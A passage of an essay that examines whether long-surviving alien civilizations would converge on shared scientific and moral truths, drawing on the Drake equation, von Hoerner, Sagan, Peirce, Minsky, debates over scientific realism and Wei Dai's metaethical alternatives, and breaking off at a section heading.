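# Whether Surviving Civilizations Across the Universe Would Converge on Objective Truth

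## The argument, its premises and its origins

According to the convergence argument, long-surviving civilizations anywhere in the universe should converge, meaning that they reach the same beliefs or values without copying one another. One premise is that mistakes about the world do more harm as technology grows more powerful, until they can destroy a species. Species that are badly wrong about nature, or about how to live, therefore tend to destroy themselves at some point in their development, and eventually only those that got these things right remain. Another premise is that there is only one truth about these things, so the surviving civilizations should agree.

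Nobody has a good claim to be the argument's author. Astronomers supplied most of its parts from the early 1960s onward, usually in passing, while they were trying to work out how many civilizations a radio telescope might hear. Put together in its strongest form, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is one coherent objective truth.
2. Technological species meet crises of their own making.
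3. Getting through those crises depends on being aligned with reality.
4. Enough such species arise, and enough of them survive.
5. So the survivors agree with one another.

"Objective" means that the truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, and "coherent" means that no part of it contradicts another. If the truth is coherent, two civilizations that believe only true things cannot contradict each other. They can still know different things, so avoiding error is not enough for them to agree fully.

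Premise 2 concerns developmental crises, which are dangers that a civilization creates through its own growth, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and environmental ruin. An asteroid impact falls outside the premise, even if good astronomers might deflect one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Here, a species is aligned with reality if its beliefs and practices fit the world well enough not to cause its own destruction. If survival were the only sign of alignment, the premise would be true by definition, and we could learn nothing from it about anyone's beliefs. To give it content, someone has to name the fatal errors in advance, for instance by predicting that a species that denies the effect of its waste gases on its climate will not last. The premise would then describe selection by survival, in which a population changes because some members disappear, with no reproduction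 or inheritance. Unlike Darwinian evolution, this process can remove civilizations but cannot breed better ones. The mathematical models later in this report are used to calculate how strong the selection would have to be.

The conclusion also has a weak version, that survivors share some beliefs, and a strong version, that they share the whole truth. Let K be the set of truths that any species must hold to get through its crises, and T the set of all truths. Read strictly, premise 3 implies that every survivor holds all the truths in K, so the weak conclusion follows if K is not empty. The strong conclusion also requires either that K equals T or that any species holding K goes on to discover the rest of T. The first is hard to believe, since survival seems not to require every truth about the distribution of prime numbers, and the premises include neither claim. K could also be empty even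 if every survivor needed some truth, because different species might need different ones. For example, one species might survive nuclear weapons because it understood deterrence and another because its religion forbade them, which would not require the two to share any belief.

### Three things "truth" may mean

Practical knowledge of nature is the kind engineers and doctors have, such as what fallout does to crops or how a pathogen spreads. A complete scientific theory would include every law of nature and get them all right. Moral truth is distinct from both. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If they are right, a civilization can be mistaken about cruelty much as it can about the weather.

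The strength of the premises depends on which kind of truth is meant. For practical knowledge, few people would dispute premise 1, and premise 3 is plausible, but the conclusion is modest, for example that old civilizations all know fallout is bad for crops. For a complete scientific theory, the problem is premise 3. No known crisis depends on the mass of the neutrino, and advances in physics made nuclear weapons possible, so knowledge can cause a crisis as well as avert one. For moral truth, premise 1 is itself disputed, and premise 3 needs the extra claim that immoral civilizations are fragile. A planetary tyranny that lasted ten million years would be a counterexample, and such a tyranny is not obviously impossible.

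Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from conflating these readings, which makes the exciting claim about moral truth seem as plausible as the claim about practical knowledge. Each reading needs to be tested separately, because showing that one is true does not show that the others are.

### The silence, the lifetime and the filter

In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch at Los Alamos with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York when he asked where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973), the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner estimated that about one star in a hundred has a habitable planet, or some 2 billion in the Galaxy, and supposed that half of all civilizations are more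 advanced than ours. Engineering on the scale of a star breaks no law of physics, and telescopes could detect its waste heat. A text from the National Space Society lists three possible explanations for the absence of any sign: the civilizations do not exist, they destroy themselves before they spread into the Galaxy, or they exist and stay hidden. The convergence argument fits awkwardly with the second explanation. It requires self-destruction to be common, since otherwise there is no selection, but it also requires some civilizations to survive, and the lack of any sign of them would still need explaining.

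The quantity that links self-destruction to the number of survivors is the civilization lifetime, L: the average time for which a technological civilization lasts or stays detectable. It is the last factor in the equation that Frank Drake proposed in 1961. In the version that the astronomer Carl Sagan (1963) used in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, the number N of civilizations able and willing to communicate is

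$$N = R_* f_p n_e f_l f_i f_c L$$

Here stars form at a rate of $R_*$ a year, a fraction $f_p$ of them have planets, and each of those systems has $n_e$ suitable planets. Life appears on a fraction $f_l$ of the suitable planets, intelligence on a fraction $f_i$ of the planets with life, and an advanced technical civilization on a fraction $f_c$ of the planets with intelligence. Sagan put in ten stars a year, 1, 1, 1, one tenth and one tenth. That leaves N equal to L divided by ten. With L below 100 years there are fewer than ten such civilizations in the Galaxy; with L above 100 million years there are more than ten million. According to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), von Hoerner, Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii all concluded that the precision of the equation depends mainly on L.

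L usually measures how long a civilization is detectable, so one that stops using radio counts as dead even if all its members survive. That difference is crucial to the convergence argument. A collapse also need not be final. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes simulations of ten possible futures for a civilization that begins on Earth, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each. The civilization was technologically active for between about 38% and 100% of its lifespan, with 100% meaning it never collapsed. A civilization that collapses and recovers has made a grave mistake but remains in the population, contrary to premise 3. As for actual data, the Center for Astrophysics' *Prospects for Life in the Galaxy* puts Earth's technological lifetime so far at only a few decades.

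The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for the step or steps that make it very unlikely that dead matter will give rise to a visible, long-lived civilization. The filter may lie early, for example at the origin of life, or late, between technology like ours and the ability to spread through the Galaxy. An early filter only reduces the number of candidates for premise 4; it eliminates nothing that has beliefs. The convergence argument needs a late filter, and a species' beliefs must affect whether it gets through. If survival were only a matter of luck, the surviving civilizations would hold as wide a mix of beliefs as those that died out.

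### Where the pieces came from

The idea that civilization brings about its own ruin is over two centuries old, and the National Space Society's text traces it to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Astronomers later tried to quantify it, beginning with von Hoerner in a 1961 article in the journal Science. Time's *Science* column reported that he thought planets suitable for life might be fairly common, and that some of their inhabitants might well be able to send radio messages between the stars. But he was gloomy about how long such civilizations would last. Sagan, replying in part to him in a 1963 paper, called his estimates of L, their lifetime, very pessimistic and his values of N, their number, correspondingly small. Sagan also mentions von Hoerner's belief that the first interstellar messages would contain instructions for avoiding self-destruction. If they did, the receivers would agree with the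 senders because they had copied them, so their agreement would not be evidence of convergence.

Von Hoerner's 1973 paper has the fuller account of premise 2. By then he was willing to try a lifetime of 100,000 years, which gives 40,000 civilizations in the Galaxy, though he called the figure "just a free guess". He named four crises of development: population explosion, self-destruction, genetic degeneration once medicine has weakened natural selection, and finally stagnation. On self-destruction, he argued that weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years and that each changeover may upset the balance of power. If each changeover carries a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of peace after n changeovers is 0.9 to the power n, which drops below one half when n reaches about 6.6, or after 46 years. The 10 per cent is an illustration that von Hoerner did not defend, but the same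 reasoning applies to any fixed risk. This is his best support for premise 3. A civilization that lasts 100,000 years cannot have kept running such a risk every seven years, so something about it must have changed.

His treatment of population has aged less well. He found that the number of people over two thousand years fitted the formula

$$N(t) = \frac{\text{const}}{t_\infty - t}$$

Here N, the number of people, grows faster than any exponential and becomes infinite at $t_\infty$, the year 2026. He did not expect an infinite population. He expected a drastic change, which people would either bring about with great effort or undergo with great suffering, and he thought that control would require regimentation by governments. Two years later, von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, showed that settling other worlds cannot solve the problem, even with perfect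 technology, because the volume within reach of a species that travels at a fixed speed grows only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any cube. But 2026 has arrived, and population growth has slowed a good deal since 1973. The Soviet astrophysicist S. A. Kaplan (1971), in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, had already warned that mechanical extrapolation always ends in "explosions" of this kind, and that none of them would actually occur. A crisis that looks unavoidable when growth is extrapolated may go away without anyone having grasped a deep truth, which should lower confidence in premise 2 as a claim about every technological species.

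Von Hoerner expected the survivors to be alike mainly in their stability. They would have very efficient safeguards against accidents and would have moved from emotion toward reason, and they might be so sober that no great enterprise tempted them any more. His description doesn't include a shared theory of nature. He did propose something like a moral requirement. He rejected the idea that egoism plus intelligence is enough, because an egoist does best when everybody else keeps to a moral code and he alone does not. But the code matters to von Hoerner for the order it keeps, and a regimented society could enforce a false one. He also assumed, on the evidence of one planet, that "our type of technical intelligence" is the general type.

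The claim that wrong ideas themselves kill is clearer in *Science and the New Humanism*, an essay from the years of the nuclear arms race. The essay argues that ideas may produce a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, just as mutant genes can be lethal to a species. This is very nearly premise 3. But the argument needs falsehood and lethality to go together, and in the essay's main example they do not. The sovereign nation-state had the job of keeping its people safe, and nuclear weapons made it obsolete in 1945. An arrangement that had worked became dangerous because its surroundings changed, though the idea of sovereignty was as true or false in 1946 as it had been in 1944.

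In 1963 Sagan described two extremes. Either a technical civilization destroys itself within about 100 years of becoming able to communicate, or it learns to live with itself in that time and is unlikely to destroy itself afterwards, in which case it may last for more than 100 million years. He judged it reasonable that at least a few per cent survive in this way, which raises the average lifetime, L, to ten million years and N to a million. Because L is a mean, it can stay this high even if nearly all civilizations die young. Sagan's estimate puts numbers on premise 4, but the "few per cent" is a hunch, and he presented it as one ("It seems more reasonable to me"). His reason for thinking the danger passes is also weak. He wrote that such a society would select its own members, so that genetic change could not dislodge it, but this addresses only biological drift, not later dangers such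 as a new weapon invented after 5,000 years.

Sagan accepted that civilizations face crises and that some survive for a long time, but he did not conclude that the survivors would converge on the truth. He wrote of "flourishing and diverse" galactic communities, and believed that after billions of years of separate biological and social evolution, any two of them must differ greatly in their habits and thought processes. He thought they would probably disagree even about which radio frequency is the obvious one to use. Their beliefs could still agree, however, just as two mathematicians may reach the same theorem by different routes.

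Premise 3 can also be built into the definition of a civilization. Kaplan's collection defines one as a highly stable state of matter that gathers information, analyses it and uses it to learn as much as possible about its environment and itself, and to develop "survival reactions". Kaplan inferred from definitions of this sort that civilizations can be expected to develop without limit and to seek contact with one another. Under such a definition, though, long life and the pursuit of knowledge necessarily go together, because a society that stopped being curious in its third century and then lived on its planet for a million years would not count as a civilization.

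Guillermo Lemarchand, an Argentine radio astronomer, gave the plainest statement of the moral reading in *Counting on Beauty* (2008). He wrote that a technological civilization cannot improve its lifetime with superior science and inferior morals. He called the combination "dynamically unstable" and said it guarantees self-destruction within the lifetimes of advanced societies, which he put at 100,000 to 1,000,000 years, with a question mark after the figures. In his view, a civilization that reaches its "technological adolescence", where he placed Earth, must become socially responsible or annihilate itself.

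Lemarchand did not say what the instability consists in. His one example is Earth, which has not destroyed itself. The time he allowed is also curiously generous: a civilization that kept its inferior morals for 100,000 years would have outlasted all of recorded human history many times over, and at any given moment a good number of such civilizations could be alive and in disagreement with their betters. Above all he assumed that there is a single scale on which the morals of any species are superior or inferior, which is premise 1 for moral truth, and a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. (Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on metaethics, has floated the related possibility that most intelligent beings share similar preferences; it belongs with the philosophical arguments about values.)

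The gap between the weak and strong conclusions is clearest in Lemarchand's next step. He asked whether a society whose members learn to live in peace with one another might extend the same benevolence to other planets. He imagined old civilizations that leave young ones alone under a *Lex Galactica*, a law of non-interference, and help other species develop their potential under a "Principle of Universal Fraternity". This is possible, but a species can stop killing its own members because it has good police or fears its own weapons, and neither gives it a reason to care about strangers who pose no threat. Surviving its own crises requires a species to show restraint at home, and Lemarchand offered no argument that this restraint would lead to fraternity with other species.

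## Philosophical arguments about a shared science

Science should be an easier case for convergence than morality, since every civilization faces the same physical world. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1987) called the inference from a shared world to a shared science the "one-world one-science argument" and judged it untenable. Carl Sagan had relied on it when he supposed that humans and aliens could start a conversation from mathematics and physics. The philosopher André Kukla also discussed the argument in a paper. In his version, as the blogger kfbaker (2016) explains it, aliens may differ from us in culture, biology and morality, but they live in the same universe.

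In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson distinguishes the claim that the same physical laws apply everywhere from the claim that everyone must discover them. Newton made the first claim when he argued that the laws governing apples also govern the moon and planets, and observations of distant galaxies support it. Sagan inferred the second claim from the first. The string theorist Thomas van Riet goes further, saying he does not doubt that aliens will discover string theory. Sagan and van Riet could both be wrong even if the same laws apply everywhere.

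### Peirce and the end of inquiry

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher C. S. Peirce defined the true opinion as the one on which all who investigate will ultimately agree. His example was measuring the speed of light. One person studies the aberration of starlight, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use apparatus on the ground. Their values differ at first but converge as each improves his method.

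Peirce wrote that humans might be perverse enough to accept an arbitrary belief for as long as they exist. But if another species with the ability and the will to investigate arose after our extinction, he argued, it would eventually reach the true opinion. This convergence doesn't depend on selection by survival, because inquirers correct their beliefs by investigating the world.

Peirce spoke of inquiry carried far enough, but he set no time limit, and even ten million years might not be enough. His definition of truth guarantees that ideal inquirers would agree, but not that real ones come close, and in later writings he treated convergence more as a hope that inquirers must adopt. Not every way of settling opinion counts as inquiry, either. In an 1877 essay, he described how an authority can settle opinion by punishing dissent. Two planets run this way might each be unanimous but have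 no reason to agree with each other.

### Ideas that any search would find

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) suggested how separate minds could arrive at the same ideas. His argument is partly economic. Every mind has limited space, time and materials, so it needs to handle complicated situations efficiently. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. Dividing scenes into objects solves this problem because some groups of features recur together. Minsky therefore expected aliens to have concepts of things, causes and goals.

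He called the other part sparseness. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he wrote out the simplest ones in turn and examined what they did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Machines that count in a slightly different way need far more complicated rules, so a search that begins with simple machines will find ordinary counting many times before it finds an alternative.

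Minsky argues that very few short sets of rules exist, though each can have an enormous number of consequences. If we change one consequence, probably no short set of rules produces the altered version. For example, if someone insists that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal zero and 4 plus 5 must equal 3, which makes the system useless for counting sheep. If someone instead tries to leave out the number 4, they have to make more and more repairs, until they have only renamed all the numbers.

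Whiteson doubts that counting is inevitable. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, he suggested that whole numbers might not come naturally to a hive mind, or to creatures whose bodies flow into one another. Minsky's machines had no bodies, which weakens the objection. But they processed separate symbols in separate steps, and counting may come easily to a machine made of countable parts.

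The theory of algorithmic complexity makes this worry precise. Let $C_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ in a programming language $U$. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$,

$$|C_U(x) - C_V(x)| \leq k$$

where $k$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. If the shortest program for $x$ is a million symbols long and $k$ is a thousand, the choice of language hardly matters. If the program is only twenty symbols long, $k$ can swamp it, and an idea that is simple in one language may be clumsy in the other. Minsky's argument is about the simplest ideas, where the theorem gives the least protection. Counting probably does turn up early in most languages anyone would think of using, but his experiment tried only one.

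He admitted that his arguments were "very weak", and that sparseness must fail once ideas become complicated enough to have many variants. He also thought the arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival and control of the physical world. This limits their support for the convergence argument, which concerns old civilizations. Also, a species that can build a nuclear weapon can presumably count, whether or not it later destroys itself. If the surviving civilizations share arithmetic, the ones that destroyed themselves had it too, so selection by survival does not explain why it is shared.

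### Whether working technology needs a true theory

The no-miracles argument covers more of physics. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to within about one part in a trillion. If the theory had nothing to do with what electrons are like, that accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence. An alien civilization whose machines work probably has a roughly true theory of how they work, and two roughly true theories of the same thing should roughly agree.

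How strong this is depends on how easily a false theory could have succeeded. Suppose that one candidate theory in a thousand is roughly true, that all the roughly true ones succeed, and that 5 per cent of the false ones succeed by luck. Then the chance that a successful theory is roughly true is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show why precision matters. Hardly any false theory would match a measurement to twelve digits by luck, whereas plenty of false theories of metal are compatible with a good sword.

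False theories have also succeeded for reasons other than luck. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which a steam engine works limit its efficiency, while treating heat as a weightless fluid. The philosopher Larry Laudan collected such cases in 1981 to argue against Putnam. Bas van Fraassen, another critic, had already offered a different explanation of success. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. This is premise 3 of the convergence argument applied to theories instead of species, but it does little to support that argument, because it explains why the surviving theories work without requiring any of them to be true.

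In their 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner argue that alien technology may not have a theory behind it. In an excerpt, *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, they observe that blacksmiths made swords that held an edge, and brewers made beer, without knowing what was happening at the microscopic level. Many places that fermented food had a god to explain it. In *Do aliens do physics?*, reposted by SoylentNews, Whiteson (2026) extends the idea to hypothetical visitors who arrive through a wormhole. They learned to open wormholes through millions of years of trial and error, and they neither know nor care why the method works.

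It is harder to believe that a species could open a wormhole without understanding physics than that it could make a sword that way. A smith can improve a sword gradually because each slightly better sword is useful, but it isn't obvious what would count as a small improvement on a failed attempt to open a wormhole. Whiteson and Warner themselves think that a species is more likely to develop advanced technology if it understands physical laws. As an example of practice without understanding, they cite doctors who handled corpses and then delivered babies without washing their hands, and wondered why so many mothers died.

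A practice can save lives even when the theory behind it is only partly right. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made his staff wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate in his maternity clinic fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. He blamed the deaths on decaying matter from corpses and knew nothing of the bacteria responsible.

Theory is especially important in developmental crises, because a species can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors. It can learn from making thousands of bad swords, but it may not survive its first nuclear war. To avoid that war, it has to predict the result, or else be lucky or very cautious. This supports premise 3 well when "truth" means practical knowledge.

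### Different inquirers, different questions

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher argues against a single science on the grounds that science depends on the inquirers' bodies, societies and interests as well as on nature. He concluded in 1987 that an alien science would differ from ours in its formulation, its subject matter and its concepts. Aliens might use a mathematics with little place for measurement, never study what we study, or divide the same phenomena into kinds for which we have no words.

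The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Earth Philosophy*, imagines a wholly liquid or gaseous planet, where scientists with liquid or gaseous brains would have no solid objects to study. Whiteson, in his conversation with Carroll, gives the example of a microscopic creature that deals with single photons and finds quantum mechanics easy. Humans describe light as partly like a wave and partly like a particle because they already understand waves and particles. Whiteson thinks that what a creature finds intuitive also determines when it stops asking for an explanation, so two species could stop at different points.

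But a science of gases does not contradict a science of solids. McGinn says that making science relative to a planet does not make truth relative, and Rescher agrees that the aliens would be dealing with the same world as we are. Their arguments therefore count most against the strong conclusion that survivors share the whole truth.

A defender of convergence can reply that old civilizations come to study things they cannot sense. Humans cannot feel neutrinos or see radio waves, yet they study both, and within a million years the gas-dwellers might study solids. But they might instead spend that time on ever finer questions about gas. Each answer in science tends to raise new questions, so an early difference in interests could grow with time. Much depends on whether the gas-dwellers are curious about things that do not affect them. Rescher expects intelligent beings to face many obstacles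 even to developing any science at all.

In *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, a review of Whiteson and Warner's book, Johnston (2025) reports that they add four terms to the Drake equation for the number of civilizations: the probability that a civilization has developed science, that we could communicate with it, that it asks questions meaningful to us, and that human science would benefit from its answers. If each probability were one half, only one civilization in sixteen would meet all four conditions. Nobody can estimate the terms, as Whiteson and Warner would probably admit, since they say we cannot know whether the desire to understand nature is common until we meet someone else. The last three terms also measure how close aliens are to us, so two alien civilizations could agree with each other perfectly and both score close to zero on them.

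### Kuhn's incommensurable theories

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) raises the more troubling possibility that rival sciences lack any neutral ground for settling their differences. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable. Lemarchand applies the idea to aliens in two forms. Two civilizations may disagree about method, so evidence that convinces one may not convince the other. Or they may use what looks like the same term with different meanings. Ptolemaic astronomers, for example, counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth. Copernicus reversed this, which changed what "planet" meant.

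"Mass" is Lemarchand's example. In Newton's mechanics, a body with mass $m$ and speed $v$ has momentum $mv$. In Einstein's it has momentum

$$\frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The two theories connect mass with energy, motion and force in different ways, so a follower of Kuhn can say that they are about different quantities. But anyone can put numbers into both formulas. At 30 kilometres per second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, they differ by about five parts in a billion. Physicists can measure such differences in faster particles, and the measurements favour Einstein. Two theories can therefore disagree about what mass is and still face the same test. Kuhn himself later said that someone can learn a foreign vocabulary even when no exact translation exists.

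Kuhn's remarks on progress are harder to answer. At the end of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he compared science to Darwinian evolution, in which species become better adapted without approaching a goal. On this view, science gets better at solving puzzles but does not get closer to a final truth, so two sciences could improve for ten million years and never converge. However, much of the old science remains in use. Engineers still plan spacecraft trajectories largely with Newton's equations, and any later theory has to reproduce those results where Newton was accurate. The agreement physicists reached after each of Kuhn's revolutions is weak evidence that separate civilizations would agree, because those physicists read the same journals and trained in the same laboratories.

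### Coherence without uniqueness

Premise 1 of the convergence argument is that there is one coherent truth. Even if this is true, more than one set of beliefs can be coherent. For example, ten yes-or-no questions whose answers do not constrain one another can be answered in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways without contradiction. At most one of these sets of answers is entirely true. A civilization could remove every inconsistency from its beliefs and still hold any of the other 1,023.

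In Euclid's geometry the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and in hyperbolic geometry they add up to less. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that if either system is consistent, so is the other, so we have to measure something to find out which one describes the space we live in.

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits at least one rival equally well. Norman Swartz stresses in *Beyond Experience* (2001) that rational people can disagree about the merits of a hypothesis, since nature is hard to understand. A new experiment often settles the matter, but some rival theories would fit the results of any experiment. Van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's belief in absolute space gives Newtonian mechanics endless versions. In one, the universe as a whole is at rest; in another, it drifts through absolute space at 5 metres per second, and in another at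 6. These versions contradict one another, but no measurement could tell them apart because everything drifts together.

Survival is a much cruder test of a theory than experiment. If two theories make the same predictions, civilizations with the same goals will act the same way whichever theory they accept, and will face the same dangers. Selection by survival therefore cannot favour either theory, even if every false belief about weapons and disease is fatal.

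In his 2026 article, Whiteson imagines aliens at a conference presenting several incompatible frameworks, each of which fits all known experiments. When a human asks which one is true, they answer that all of them are, and wonder why anyone would choose. His real-world example is weather forecasters, who consult several models that routinely disagree. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters know that each model is an approximation, and they don't believe that contradictory forecasts can both be true. A civilization can likewise use several incompatible models and still believe that there is only one reality.

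### One thrown ball, two descriptions

Whiteson also mentions a case from school physics, which is worth working through. Throw a one-kilogram ball straight up at 10 metres per second, ignore the air, and take the acceleration due to gravity, $g$, as 10 metres per second squared. (A sideways throw only adds a steady drift.) On Newton's account, gravity pulls on the ball at every instant with a force $mg$, and the acceleration $\ddot{y}$ follows from

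$$m\ddot{y} = -mg$$

The height after $t$ seconds is then $y = 10t - 5t^2$. The ball rises 5 metres in the first second and is back in the hand after two.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mechanics, in the form that William Rowan Hamilton gave it in the 1830s, gets the same result without mentioning a force. It starts from both ends of the flight: the ball leaves the hand at zero seconds and is there again at two. For every imaginable path between those events, we calculate a quantity called the action,

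$$S = \int_0^2 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{y}^2 - mgy\right)dt$$

where $\dot{y}$ is the ball's speed. This is the energy of motion minus the energy of height, added up over the flight. The ball follows the path for which $S$ is least.

To see this in numbers, take the paths $y = ht(2-t)$, which all start and end in the hand and reach a height of $h$ metres after one second. Their action is

$$S = \tfrac{4}{3}(h^2 - 10h)$$

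A ball that stays in the hand has an action of 0. A peak of 4 metres gives −32, a peak of 5 gives about −33.3, and a peak of 6 gives −32. The 5-metre path has the least action, and it is the path Newton's equation predicts.

The agreement is general. Add to a path any detour $\eta(t)$ that is zero at both ends. After an integration by parts, the action changes by

$$\Delta S = -\int_0^2 (m\ddot{y} + mg)\,\eta\,dt + \tfrac{1}{2}m\int_0^2 \dot{\eta}^2\,dt$$

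The second term is never negative. If the path obeys Newton's equation, the first term is zero, so no detour can lower the action. If it does not, some small detour makes the first term negative enough to lower the action. A path therefore has the least action exactly when it obeys Newton's equation.

Newton's laws and the principle of least action explain a thrown ball's flight differently. In Newton's account, a force acts on the ball now, and the present produces the future. The least-action account has no force, and the point where the ball is caught helps determine the path it takes to get there. Aliens who thought of time as a finished whole might find the least-action account obvious and Newton's strange. Both accounts predict the same path, so no experiment with the ball could show either to be wrong.

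Most physicists would say that the two versions don't disagree about anything, because they are two ways of doing the same calculation. The philosopher John D. Norton has argued that when a short proof shows two theories to be equivalent in their predictions, they are probably versions of one theory. The proof here takes one line of algebra, which supports his view. Still, civilizations that began with different versions might look for their next theory in different places. Friction is easy to include in Newton's version and awkward to include in the other, while Richard Feynman built a formulation of quantum mechanics on the action in the 1940s.

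Structural realism suggests that surviving civilizations would share the mathematical structure of their theories. The philosopher John Worrall defended structural realism in 1989 with an example from optics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether filling space. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory replaced the elastic vibrations with electric and magnetic fields, but Fresnel's equations stayed the same. Worrall concluded that science gets the mathematical structure of the world right, even when it is wrong about what has that structure. This keeps what is plausible in the no-miracles argument and allows for Laudan's false but successful theories. On this view, two old civilizations would agree that $y = 10t - 5t^2$ but might never agree on whether forces exist.

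The prediction that surviving civilizations would share the structure of their theories may be too weak, or the structure may be too hard to identify. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman showed the first problem in 1928. If we say only that some relations among things have a certain structure, we have said almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit. We have to specify which relations we mean, and then we are describing more than structure. On the second problem, Jill North argued in 2009 that Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of mechanics differ in structure, although most textbooks treat them as equivalent. If philosophers on Earth cannot agree on when two theories have the same structure, the prediction that surviving civilizations would share it is rather vague.

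### What a radio builder must know

Lemarchand answers this scepticism with the practical argument that we need to understand only those aliens who build radio or laser transmitters, because we have no way to find any others. Anyone who builds a transmitter must have solved certain problems, and those problems have much the same solutions everywhere. He therefore expects the builders to think enough like us for us to understand them.

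The first half of this is convincing. A radio wave's frequency multiplied by its wavelength equals the speed of light, so a signal at 100 megahertz has a wavelength of 3 metres, and a simple antenna for it should be about 1.5 metres long. An engineer who gets that length wrong by a factor of two will build a poor antenna, whatever she believes about the nature of waves. She also needs some way to make a current oscillate, to pick out one frequency and to tell a signal from noise. Aliens might write these relations in an unfamiliar notation, or know them only as rules of thumb, but they would have to follow them to build a working radio.

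The history of radio shows how little else is necessary. Pioneers such as Oliver Lodge believed that the waves travelled through an ether, and their equipment worked. When Guglielmo Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic in 1901, the accepted physics suggested that the waves should have carried straight on into space instead of following the curve of the Earth. Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside did not propose until the following year that a layer of the upper atmosphere sends them back. Building a radio therefore requires a fair amount of practical knowledge, accurate within the range the builder uses, but not Maxwell's theory, let alone the quantum theory that underlies it.

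Civilizations that share the same physics may still not understand each other. Whiteson told Carroll that he once showed some graduate students the plaque on NASA's Pioneer probes, which includes a coded description of a hydrogen atom. Although the students were human, like the plaque's designers, they had made no progress after an hour. Their failure doesn't mean they lacked the physics, but it suggests that shared physics may not be enough to read a message about it.

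Lemarchand's reply also narrows the question. It considers only civilizations that send signals, which is suitable for a search for signals, but the convergence argument is about all survivors. He allows that aliens might live where neither science nor technology is necessary for survival. An ocean species that bred its tools instead of building them could create a plague, survive it and live for another ten million years without ever making a radio. That species would count as a survivor even though Lemarchand's search could leave it out.

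## Philosophical arguments about shared values

Anyone who applies the convergence argument to moral truth has to explain how old civilizations would come to agree without experiments. Two civilizations that disagree about the speed of light can both measure it again, but they have no instrument for checking whether cruelty is wrong.

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a scenario in which most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. In this scenario, there are facts about what a being should prefer, just as there may be facts about how it should make decisions, and species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover all of these facts. Exceptions occasionally arise, such as paperclip maximizers, which want only to make as many paperclips as possible. But they remain a minor presence, or more sophisticated minds take them over.

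In Dai's scenario, civilizations agree because they have learned the facts. He does not say that ignorant civilizations destroy themselves, and he also considers five other possibilities plausible.

| Possibility | Dai's label | What old civilizations would share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced species discover them | Realist and internalist | Most of their values |
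| 2. There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind | Realist and externalist | Moral values, alongside others peculiar to each |
| 3. There are only facts about how to turn emotions, drives and intuitions into consistent preferences | Relativist | A method that gives each a different result |
| 4. There are no such facts either, but each individual's reflection settles on a stable answer | Subjectivist | Standards of rationality |
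| 5. Reflection can end anywhere, depending on details such as whether you had coffee first | Moral anti-realist | Standards of rationality |
| 6. There are no facts even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist | Nothing in particular |

Only the first two cases include truths about value that hold for everyone. Civilizations might share values in the other cases too, for instance because they evolved in similar ways, as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out. But then the truth of those values would not explain the agreement.

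In the most recent PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, about 62 per cent of the professional philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent favoured anti-realism, compared with 56 and 28 per cent in 2009. Premise 1 is therefore a respectable position even for moral truth. But the survey did not cover whether aliens would find the same moral truths, and a realist can doubt that they would. Some realists, following Aristotle, think that goodness consists in the flourishing of one's own kind of creature, and what helps humans flourish might harm a species that lives in hives.

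### Rules that any society needs

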